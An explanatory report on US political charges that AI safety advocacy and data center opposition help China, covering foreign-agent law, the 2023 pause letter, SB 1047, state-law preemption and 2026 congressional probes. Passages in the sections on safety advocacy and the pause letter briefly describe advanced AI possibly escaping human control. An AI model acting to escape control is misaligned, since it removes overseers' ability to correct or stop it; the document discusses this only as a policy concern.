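# The charge that AI safety advocacy helps China, and its Cold War precedents

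## What the charge says and which laws stand behind it

People in the United States who want the government to regulate artificial intelligence, or want AI companies to slow down, regularly hear that they are helping China. Reuters' *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump wrote on September 14, 2026 of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The reasoning is that China is the main rival of the US in AI, and many officials expect the leading country to gain military and economic power, so anything that holds American companies back seems to help China.

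During the Cold War, American politicians and officials made much the same charge against scholars of China, social scientists and the foundations that funded them, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, advocates of a nuclear test ban and, in the early 1980s, the nuclear freeze movement. The rival then was the Soviet Union or Communist China. Then as now, the accusers often didn't make clear exactly what they were alleging.

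### Effect, manipulation and agency

A remark like Trump's can contain up to three claims, which differ greatly in how serious they are and how to check them.

The claim of effect is that a policy would help a rival country, regardless of its supporters' motives or finances. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, made it in July 2026, when he complained that politicians were banning new data centers and said, "This is how you lose the AI race." The journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) collected this remark and several like it in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*. Supporting a claim of effect requires a forecast of how far ahead of China the US would be with and without the policy. That means estimating how much a rule would slow American laboratories and what Chinese laboratories would do in the meantime. If Chinese laboratories learn largely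 by copying American models, for instance, slowing American laboratories would slow them too.

The claim of manipulation is that a rival country is steering sincere supporters of a policy without their knowledge. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network led by the Chinese Communist Party that was, he wrote, "attempting to manipulate U.S. policy and public opinion on data centers." To support such a claim, investigators must trace an influence operation to a foreign government and show that real Americans saw the material and that it influenced some of them. The second requirement is usually harder to meet, because an operation that promotes an opinion millions of people already hold leaves very little evidence of its own effect.

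The claim of agency is that supporters knowingly work for, or take money from, a rival country. Cotton also made this claim in his letter, alleging that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of a network of US nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. (Klippenstein, who posted the letter with his article, is scornful of the investigation.) A claim of agency needs proof of direction or payment, such as contracts, transfers or emailed instructions, and some sign that the people involved knew whom they were serving. Cotton complained that prosecutors had not charged any entity in the network under the main law on foreign agents.

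Proof of one of these claims does not prove another. A bill might require AI companies to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. If it shortened American laboratories' lead by three months, the claim of effect would be true, even if none of the bill's supporters had ever met a Chinese official. If Chinese accounts were promoting the bill online, that would be evidence of an operation. But the bill could still leave China no better off, because Beijing may have misjudged its own interest or may only want to set Americans against each other. Even a paid agent can campaign for a law that would be good for the United States. A foreign payment is a fair reason to ask what the payer hopes to gain, but it doesn't show what effect the law would have.

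In practice people blur these claims, which is tempting because the claim of effect is the easiest to argue for and the claim of agency does the most damage to the person accused. A speaker who argues that China would benefit from a policy, and lets the audience infer that China is behind it, does that damage without having to produce bank records. Advocates can confuse the claims too. Someone who shows that she has never taken money from abroad has answered the claim of agency, but not the claim that her policy would help China.

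### Safety advocates and data center opponents

AI safety advocacy means public work for laws, standards, a slowdown or a pause meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It focuses on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Among other harms, advocates fear that these models could help people make weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape human control.

Some of the demands would burden companies far more than others. Some advocates want developers or outside examiners to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Some want disclosure rules that would make companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Others want a slowdown, which people in the industry also call "pacing", or a pause, which would stop the development of more capable models for a time. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)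 reports that heads of AI companies have also supported a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing would be worth the drawbacks and asked the government to help with international coordination.

Lumping these demands together makes the claim of effect almost impossible to assess. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time. If American companies alone paused for a long time, they could lose their lead. China might cheat on a pause that bound both countries, so many proposals depend on verification, the technical means of checking that the other side keeps an agreement.

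People who oppose data centers mostly worry about things other than AI safety. A data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run AI models, and it needs a lot of electricity and often a lot of water for cooling. AFP's *Trump attacks AI data centre critics* (2026) reports that polls show a majority of Americans now oppose building the centers, amid complaints about rising electricity bills and noise. A resident who objects to the hum of cooling fans may have no opinion about whether AI could escape human control, and would be content if the company built the same center 200 miles away. That move wouldn't address a safety advocate's concern, because the model trained there would be just as dangerous.

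People treat the two groups as one movement partly because they overlap. Some campaigners distrust AI companies for both groups' reasons, and some favor a halt to data center construction because it would slow AI down. For someone who wants to build quickly, both kinds of protest also have a similar effect, since they reduce and delay the supply of computing power. Merging the groups is politically useful too. In a single sentence, Trump called both the people who say AI will destroy the world and the people who say data centers are bad for a neighborhood "Revolutionaries". His critics also merge them. Klippenstein's headline is about "AI critics", although the letter from Cotton that he reproduces concerns data centers and other infrastructure.

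The charge merges opposition to data centers with the campaign for safety testing, though the two have different organizations, donors and arguments. If investigators found that a Chinese-funded group had spread material against data centers, that would not show that anyone had steered the campaign for safety testing.

### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

An accusation in a speech may harm only the reputation of the accused, but officials also have legal tools that can turn it into a penalty. The best known is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda. FARA allows people to speak for a foreign government, but it requires those who do political work for a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department, disclose their contracts and payments, and label the material they distribute.

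Under the text in the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act*, a foreign principal can be a foreign government or political party, an organization based abroad or set up under foreign law, or nearly any individual outside the United States. The term therefore applies to a charity in London or a professor in Toronto as well as to a hostile government.

To be an "agent", a person must meet two conditions. First, a foreign principal, or an intermediary whom a foreign principal directs or largely finances, must have given the person an order or a "request", or must direct or control what the person does. Second, the person must do at least one of the following inside the United States in the foreign principal's interests: engage in political activities, do public relations or similar work, raise or hand out money, or represent the principal before US officials. "Political activities" include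 anything that the person intends or expects to influence officials, or any section of the public, on American policy. Nearly all AI safety advocacy would meet that description, as would nearly all advocacy on anything, so whether an advocate counts as an agent depends on the first condition.

The law is vague about who counts as an agent, and no contract is necessary. In *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, the Justice Department asks whether a person's activities "may be fairly attributed to a foreign principal". Shared opinions are not enough. In its guide to the act, the law firm Caplin & Drysdale cites a court ruling that common personnel, shared facilities and "coincidence in views" did not make one party the agent of another. The most important legal point for AI safety advocates is that a person whose position happens to suit Beijing, and who has had no request or instruction from abroad,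 is not a foreign agent under FARA, even if their advocacy does help China.

But a single "request" can be enough in principle, and the watchdog group POGO, in *Justice Department Reveals (Some) of How It Interprets Foreign Influence Law*, criticizes the department for giving little guidance on the word. POGO warns that the definition could catch groups such as Greenpeace or Amnesty International, which may take some foreign money while they try to influence US policy. ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits* describes an October 2024 case in which the department told an American consultant to register for climate advocacy on behalf of a foreign nonprofit, including a push for sanctions on a foreign country's fossil fuels. By the same logic, an American who lobbies for an AI law under the direction of a European charity may well have to register, though the registration would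 not be evidence of a link to China.

Exemptions cover commerce, legal representation, and religious, academic or scientific work, among other things. According to the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the academic exemption no longer applies once a person engages in political activities for the foreign principal, and anyone who relies on an exemption has to prove that it applies. The department usually starts with a letter of inquiry, and it can ask a court to order registration. A willful violation carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, and a convicted noncitizen can face deportation.

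### Section 951

Section 951 of the federal criminal code is narrower and harsher. Anyone who acts in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General faces up to ten years in prison. GovInfo's *Agents of foreign governments* defines an agent as someone who "agrees to operate" subject to the direction or control of a foreign government or official, so the law does not cover acting for a foreign charity. But the activity need not be political, and prosecutors need not show that the agent stole secrets.

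Justia's *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), an appeal in the case of a consultant whom prosecutors accused of secretly acting for Turkey, addressed what sort of agreement is enough. According to the summary in Circuit Barrister's *Fourth Circuit* (2021), the court required more than a one-sided arrangement but less than an employer's control. It also accepted circumstantial evidence. Someone whom a foreign government manipulates without her knowledge hasn't agreed to anything, so the claim of manipulation, even if true, doesn't make her a criminal under this law.

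Most Section 951 cases look like spying. The law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) describes the typical case as clandestine conduct, information gathering or the purchase of technology. Wiley wrote it after the Justice Department issued a public notice about both laws that September. The department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) describes one such case, an alleged scheme to surveil a Silicon Valley technology and defense company. Prosecutions are also rare. TRAC, a research project that compiles federal court data, counted three under Section 951 from the start of the fiscal year in October 2025 up to May 2026.

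Enforcement policy has moved in two directions, which makes it hard for an advocate to work out her own risk. In February 2025 the Attorney General told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under both laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). In September 2025 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-7, gave new priority to FARA cases against nongovernmental organizations and against Americans with close foreign ties, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*. Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst* reports that prosecutors have since dropped a case against a former CIA analyst accused of secretly aiding South Korea in return for expensive gifts. But in May 2026 they won a FARA conviction of a former congressman, David Rivera, over a secret lobbying campaign, according to Holtzman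 Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*.

### Taxes, clearances and hearings

The remaining instruments need much less proof, or none.

Tax-exempt status frees a US nonprofit from income tax and, for many nonprofits, lets donors deduct their gifts. The IRS can revoke it if an organization breaks the conditions, for example if a charity supports a candidate for office or lobbies too much. Agreeing with a foreign government is not a breach. But an audit is expensive, and donors may leave long before the IRS reaches a decision.

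A security clearance is official permission to see secret information. The government can withdraw one because of doubt alone, without proving disloyalty, and foreign contacts are among the standard grounds for doubt. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since mostly left the decision to the executive branch. Most campaigners never had a clearance, but for a scientist who advises the government on weapons or an AI researcher who works on classified projects, losing one can end that part of their career.

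A congressional committee can summon people, demand their papers and question them in public, and a witness who refuses risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. The committee cannot convict anyone of being a foreign agent, but it also doesn't have to meet any standard of proof, and the Constitution protects its members from libel suits over what they say in hearings. A hearing can therefore seriously damage a person's reputation on less evidence than any of the other instruments.

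### Five questions for each case

The AI disputes and the Cold War cases differ in a hundred ways, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

What was the charge? "This helps Moscow" and "Moscow pays them" are different charges and need separate treatment, even when the same person makes both. What evidence did the accusers have at the time, and what did archives or trials bring out later? The later evidence matters because some Cold War accusers turned out to be partly right. What instrument did officials use, if they acted at all? Did the accused deny the connection, argue that the policy was good for the United States anyway, open their books, or attack the accuser? What happened to the influence of the accused?

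The last question is the hardest to answer. Acquittals are a poor guide, because people can win every legal case and officials can still stop consulting them. A better measure is whether members of the group kept testifying, advising and getting grants in security policy, and whether the government later adopted something like what they had asked for.

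## The China argument against the pause letter and state AI laws, 2023 to 2025

From 2023 to 2025, critics of AI regulation who brought up China mostly argued that a pause or a new law would make the United States lose its lead. They seldom suggested that anyone was working for Beijing. Senator Ted Cruz made the most prominent demand for a foreign-agent investigation in those years, and it concerned Britain and the European Union.

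### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and the number of signatures eventually passed 31,000. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly.

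Within days, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). But he also wanted to get everyone together "ASAP" to discuss "appropriate guardrails", according to the South China Morning Post.

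There was a good argument behind Schmidt's remark. The letter doesn't mention China. It called for a pause by "all key actors", but the limit it proposed was GPT-4, and no Chinese laboratory was known to have a model that good in March 2023. In practice, the pause would have stopped only a handful of Western companies, including OpenAI and Google, while Chinese engineers could have kept working up to the limit.

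The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" That forecast about the size of the American lead may well have been right, but it only covers a pause that ends after six months. In the answer just before it, the institute had conceded that the safety measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so a critic could fairly ask what would happen once the six months were over.

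The institute also argued that nobody "wins" by building a system that nobody can control. This is a deeper disagreement with Schmidt. Being first to build a superhuman system could be worth a great deal if its makers can probably control it, but it is worthless to any country if the system is likely to escape. People who disagree about the China argument often disagree about whether the makers could keep control, and better estimates of China's progress won't resolve that disagreement.

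Google CEO Sundar Pichai had raised a similar problem a week before Schmidt, but his didn't depend on China. Fortune (2023) reports that an interviewer asked him why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he answered. Any company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. Congress could solve that problem among American companies with a law that binds them all. It can't bind Chinese companies, which is why the China objection remained after people started talking about laws.

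In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the greatest risk of AI was "that China wins global AI dominance". Schmidt had cited China as a reason to reject one proposal, but Andreessen ranked Chinese dominance above every danger in the pause letter and concluded that American companies should build AI as fast as they could.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance made the argument too. Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether Americans would end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the US paused and China did not. He was more uncertain than most people who quote him, but even when asked about an emergency, his first worry was that China would carry on.

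Neither Vance nor Schmidt said what he would think of a pause that China joined. This exasperates pause campaigners. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a negotiated pause for both countries, and the opponent keeps explaining why the US must not pause alone. The satire is a little unfair, since one can doubt that China would sign such an agreement or keep it, and the 2023 letter did not explain how to bring China in. But the objection to a unilateral pause, that China would overtake the US, does not answer the proposal for a joint pause, which depends on verifying that both countries comply.

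The objection is now so common that PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, includes the question "If we Pause, what about China?" in its *FAQ*, alongside "Who is paying you?"

### California's SB 1047

The pause letter had no legal force. The first big fight over a binding American law for frontier AI was in California in 2024, about SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener.

The bill applied only to developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model. Few if any models then on the market were that large. Before training, the developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers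 of people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state attorney general could sue them.

Most of the opposition to the bill wasn't about China. Start-ups, investors and academics said that it would make developers liable for what strangers did with their models, and that companies would stop releasing models for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI made the best-known national security argument. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that AI's importance for "U.S. competitiveness and national security" meant that the federal government should regulate frontier models. This claim is weaker than Schmidt's because Kwon was arguing about which government should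 write the rules, and a federal law with the same text would have met his objection.

Wiener agreed that Congress would be the better place to legislate but said he doubted it would act. He also pointed out that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so moving to Texas wouldn't exempt a company.

Supporters also argued that the bill would help national security by making American models harder to steal. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, endorsed it partly because of its security requirements, and warned that adversaries could steal a powerful system from a leading laboratory. A stolen copy of the best American model would help another country catch up cheaply, so the bill might have slowed American companies but also made it harder for China to catch up by theft. Hardly anyone on either side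 tried to work out which effect was larger.

The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The China argument had been part of the debate over the bill, but his veto message doesn't mention China. Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he was plainly worried about driving innovation away. But his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that a small model used in a risky setting might be more dangerous than a large one, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also rejected the idea that California should wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

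### Ted Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

On November 21, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that studies AI policy. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and about to become its chairman. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he argued that GovAI should have registered under FARA, the law on foreign agents.

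All the foreign influence he alleged was European. He wrote that European governments had long regulated American internet companies in Europe and "have now moved to regulate within the United States, too." He listed the European Union's AI Act, an EU office in San Francisco, a British plan to open one there, an agreement between the US and Britain on testing AI models, and an AI treaty that the Biden administration had signed with the EU and other countries.

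Some of his evidence showed that GovAI was foreign: it was based in Britain, most of its directors were foreign citizens, its director lived in Britain, and its American branch had only a "virtual office". The rest showed that it took part in American policy. GovAI had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum on AI, sent staff to lobby in Washington and joined a federal consortium on AI safety. A draft federal guideline on the misuse of AI models cited it several times. That same week it was hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

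All of this was public, and much of it came from GovAI's own website and annual report. American officials had also invited several of the items, since the agencies had asked for comments and senators had organized the forum.

The letter's legal argument is muddled but not absurd. Cruz wrote that GovAI "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'", and concluded that it should register. But under FARA the agent registers, not the principal. A better argument would be that GovAI in Britain was the foreign principal and its American branch or visiting staff were its agents. Those agents might have had to register, because FARA covers private foreign organizations as well as governments. Cruz correctly argued that political activity cancels the exemption for academic work. He didn't discuss another exemption, which lets people who lobby for a private foreign organization register under the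 ordinary lobbying law instead.

His political claim, that European governments were regulating America through GovAI, needed much more evidence. He would have needed an instruction from one of those governments, or money with conditions attached. He had only a jointly hosted conference and some "research collaborations" with the AI Safety Institute, which show that GovAI and the British government knew each other and agreed on a good deal.

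Cruz also described AI safety in terms its advocates would hardly recognize. He wrote that people worried about "safety" meant disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, and that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". The conference he was complaining about was about companies' plans for severe risks from frontier AI. His description helped him by turning a dispute about dangerous technology into one about censorship, which his voters already cared about.

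Cruz brought up China near the end, as a competitor. He wrote that tying American policy to Europe's would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation", while China, "rather than putting onerous, unnecessary regulations on AI development", was building AI systems for other countries. This is a claim about the effect of such a policy, and he supported it with a magazine article about China's plans abroad and a Fox News story in which experts warned that regulation could let China dominate. He did not mention that China had its own rules, which since August 2023 had required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public.

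So Cruz suggested that the advocates served one set of foreigners and that their policy would help another. He never alleged that China had paid or directed GovAI. But in the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), his office put "potentially illegal foreign influence" in the headline and mentioned American firms working "to outpace China" a few paragraphs below, so a hurried reader could easily have connected the two.

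In a brief reply, GovAI's spokesperson told reporters that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). GovAI did not attack Cruz or argue publicly about FARA or China.

Cruz had asked for documents by December 12, including any communications between the Justice Department and GovAI about registration. The department didn't immediately respond when FedScoop asked about its plans (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*), and no public enforcement action against GovAI is known to have followed. Garland had only two months left in office, and his successor limited criminal FARA cases in February 2025, which made a prosecution very unlikely. But she also told the department's FARA unit to focus on civil enforcement and guidance,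 according to the law firm Saul Ewing (2026), so officials could still have asked GovAI to register.

The idea persisted after the pause letter. In July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department to look for violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act by foreign-linked groups in the AI debate. He asked specifically about funding "connected to adversarial governments" (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026), a description that does not fit Britain.

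### The attempt to bar state AI laws

Cruz had more success, for a while, with the claim that regulating AI would have the effect of helping China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". By then OpenAI had told the White House that a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how narrow the American lead was, and had asked for relief from state AI laws.

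Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on a subject. Later that May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, notes that this moratorium would have replaced those laws "with essentially nothing". In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition of receiving federal broadband money.

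Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies answered to one government. Opposition came from across the political spectrum. Republican governors objected that Washington was taking away their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. Senator Josh Hawley also opposed the moratorium, although a few months earlier he had introduced a bill to cut off American cooperation with China on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the *New York Times* that he sympathized with the worry about China, which had led him to argue for tighter export controls on chips, but that a ten-year ban on state laws was "far too blunt an instrument".

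On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed, so the vote does not show that all 99 senators rejected the China argument. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributes the failure to bad drafting and to the contortions needed to fit it into a budget bill. Before the vote Cruz told the Senate that many people hated the moratorium, including China, Newsom and the head of a teachers' union. He had moved, in passing, from saying that a policy helps China to saying that China wants it, and he offered no evidence about what Beijing thought.

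Trump revived the plan in November 2025. He wrote on social media that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race", and he asked Congress to put one into the annual defense bill. Opponents now answered the claim directly. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Matsui (2025), lawmakers called it "simply wrong" to assume that guardrails were incompatible with American leadership. They argued that if Congress blocked state laws without replacing them, public trust would erode and "U.S. competitiveness will suffer." They gave no more evidence for this predicted effect than Trump had given for his.

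Republican leaders dropped the measure from the defense bill in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. In its opening section he wrote that the US was in a race with "adversaries" and that, to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He named no country there, but at the signing he told reporters that Chinese companies had a single place to go for approval. Because a president can't repeal state laws by executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding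 from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws.

### Where preemption stands

Congress has not passed that law. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, several bills from 2026 offer federal rules in exchange for overriding the states'. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They then introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety plans and independent checks of advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no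 way to report violations. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, so his change of position matters for the China argument. A federal law that requires safety plans and outside checks takes up engineers' time, just as state laws do. Someone who believes that any such burden gives China the lead should oppose it too, but someone who objects only to fifty different rulebooks can support it. Trump's demand for "one Federal Standard" was compatible with a strict standard, though few who repeated it in 2025 seem to have had one in mind.

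Meanwhile, states have kept legislating. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier AI bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were still debating in late November how to set up federal guardrails quickly in the next Congress. Until Congress acts, state AI laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

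## Investigations of Chinese influence on opposition to data centers, 2026

Before 2026, politicians who brought up China in arguments about AI rules mostly meant that a rule would make the United States lose its lead. In the summer of 2026, senior Republicans began to allege that China was stirring up opposition to data centers, which had become very unpopular. They repeatedly cited the same few reports.

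The most influential of these investigations was Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on May 18, 2026 by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin. It describes three sources of foreign influence on the campaign: Chinese state media, the network of American nonprofits that Neville Roy Singham funds from Shanghai, and "foreign-billionaire dark money". Lyman had been an adviser and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Domino Theory, an outlet that covers Asian politics.

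### From the FBI to the IRS

On June 4, Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two other Republicans wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel and to Trump's science advisers. They asked for a briefing by June 18 on "evidence that strongly suggests" foreign campaigns against American AI development, Gizmodo reports. Their evidence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute and from Power the Future, a group that campaigns for fossil fuels, according to ICNL's *Congressional Investigations*, a running list of inquiries into nonprofits. In E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, Guthrie calls it a "fact" that entities backed by the Chinese Communist Party "may be attempting to influence" decisions on data centers, though "may" leaves open whether they are doing so.

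Senator Tom Cotton's letter, which asked the Justice Department for "a full investigation", followed on June 10.

On July 21, Representative Lance Gooden and five other House members sent the department their own request. In a footnote, they cited a Fox News report that the department had already opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. If that report is correct, prosecutors can compel banks to hand over records, the kind of evidence needed to show that someone acted as a foreign agent.

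The same day, the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed three nonprofits in the network: The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and the Tricontinental Institute for Social Research. The committee wanted documents on their foreign donors and their communications with Singham. It had been asking them about foreign money since 2025, before data centers became part of the inquiry. The groups had raised legal objections, and the committee replied that the First Amendment does not "categorically shield an organization from congressional inquiry", according to ICNL.

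Trump joined in at the end of August, saying that China could not be happier about the backlash against data centers and telling skeptics to enjoy being "backwards and poor" (Christoph, 2026, *Trump Tears Into Data Center Skeptics*). He began to talk of a conspiracy and of traitors two weeks later.

On September 10 the House Science Committee wrote to the Sierra Club, 350.org, Oil Change International and the Indivisible Project, and to the National Science Foundation, raising concerns about foreign, especially Chinese, influence on AI and energy policy. It asked the four groups for documents about their foreign funders and for any analysis they had made of whether they should register under FARA. Three of the four work on climate or the environment.

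On September 23, committee chairmen Jason Smith (Ways and Means) and John Moolenaar (Select Committee on China) asked the IRS to look into nonprofits with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party. They wanted to know whether these groups had broken the rules for tax exemption by "peddling disinformation campaigns" against data center construction.

The same two men had written to the Treasury and the IRS in April, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026). That letter was mainly about charities that had endorsed political candidates or raised money for them. Its legal argument was stronger because a charity that backs a candidate breaks a clear rule, while it is much less clear which rule a charity breaks by making false claims about a data center.

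Smith went further in an interview with NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, and called on Bessent to strip such groups of their status. A member of Congress may write to the IRS about a named group, but a Treasury secretary who passed the request on could be committing a crime. In a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published on September 2, senators reminded Bessent that federal law forbids senior executive officials to ask the IRS, even indirectly, to audit a particular taxpayer. A willful violation carries up to five years in prison. The senators were responding to a *New York Post* report that Treasury officials were drawing up plans against left-leaning nonprofits and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections.

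On October 13, Ways and Means wrote again to the three Singham groups and appeared to threaten their officials and staff with subpoenas to testify. ICNL's list, updated on November 2, includes no later step against any of the groups in the data center dispute.

### The Justice Department's notice

On September 16, between the Science Committee's letters and the one to the IRS, the Justice Department published a notice about unregistered foreign agents. The notice named no group and did not mention AI. It reminded the public that FARA and Section 951 apply to citizens and foreigners alike, and warned that foreign governments use "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" to influence public debate illegally or to "suborn sedition".

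Many people connected the notice with AI because Trump had posted about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI two days earlier. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, quotes a passage in the notice about people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", and notes that the department included "public demonstrations" among the activities it had in mind. He concludes that the real targets are ordinary protesters.

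He may be right about the motive, but he makes the law sound broader than it is, since a protester who isn't acting for anyone abroad doesn't have to register. She might still stay home if she has read that demonstrators face prosecution for furthering a foreign power's goals.

Lawyers who work on FARA have been calmer. The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, presents the notice as a reminder and stresses that FARA exists mainly to make foreign influence public. Wiley also thinks the notice may signal more enforcement after a quiet year, and advises organizations that do political work for foreign principals to make sure they comply. The page for *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, a podcast by Aaron and Hickey (2026), calls the announcement "unusual". Adam Hickey is a former senior official in the department's national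 security division.

The notice therefore creates no new duty, but it may make a letter of inquiry more likely, and even answering one can be expensive for a small nonprofit.

Caplin & Drysdale regards NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum of September 2025, as the most important development in FARA enforcement of the preceding year. The memorandum's priorities include "American citizens residing abroad", a description that fits Singham. A homeland security official told Klippenstein in 2025 that the government was scrutinizing Singham under the memorandum.

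### The ChatGPT accounts

The best public evidence of a covert operation comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on the day of Cotton's letter. OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that it judged likely to have originated in China. Between them, the operators tried to influence American debates about tariffs and data centers.

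OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) reports that the operators of the data center cluster typed their instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese. The posts purported to come from Americans of various backgrounds, and the operators put them on several social media platforms. They also made comics. Some of the material warned that data centers could overload the power grid and cause blackouts, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank.

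This is evidence for the claim of manipulation, or at least for its first half, because people in China pretended to be Americans to turn other Americans against data centers. It is not evidence for the claim of agency, because operators who use fake American personas don't need to recruit real Americans.

Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that the campaigns don't appear to have been effective. OpenAI needs many data centers, so it had a commercial reason to make foreign opposition to them look strong. This makes its evidence that the campaign was weak easier to believe. OpenAI did argue that the operation was significant because Beijing was "testing narratives against AI infrastructure".

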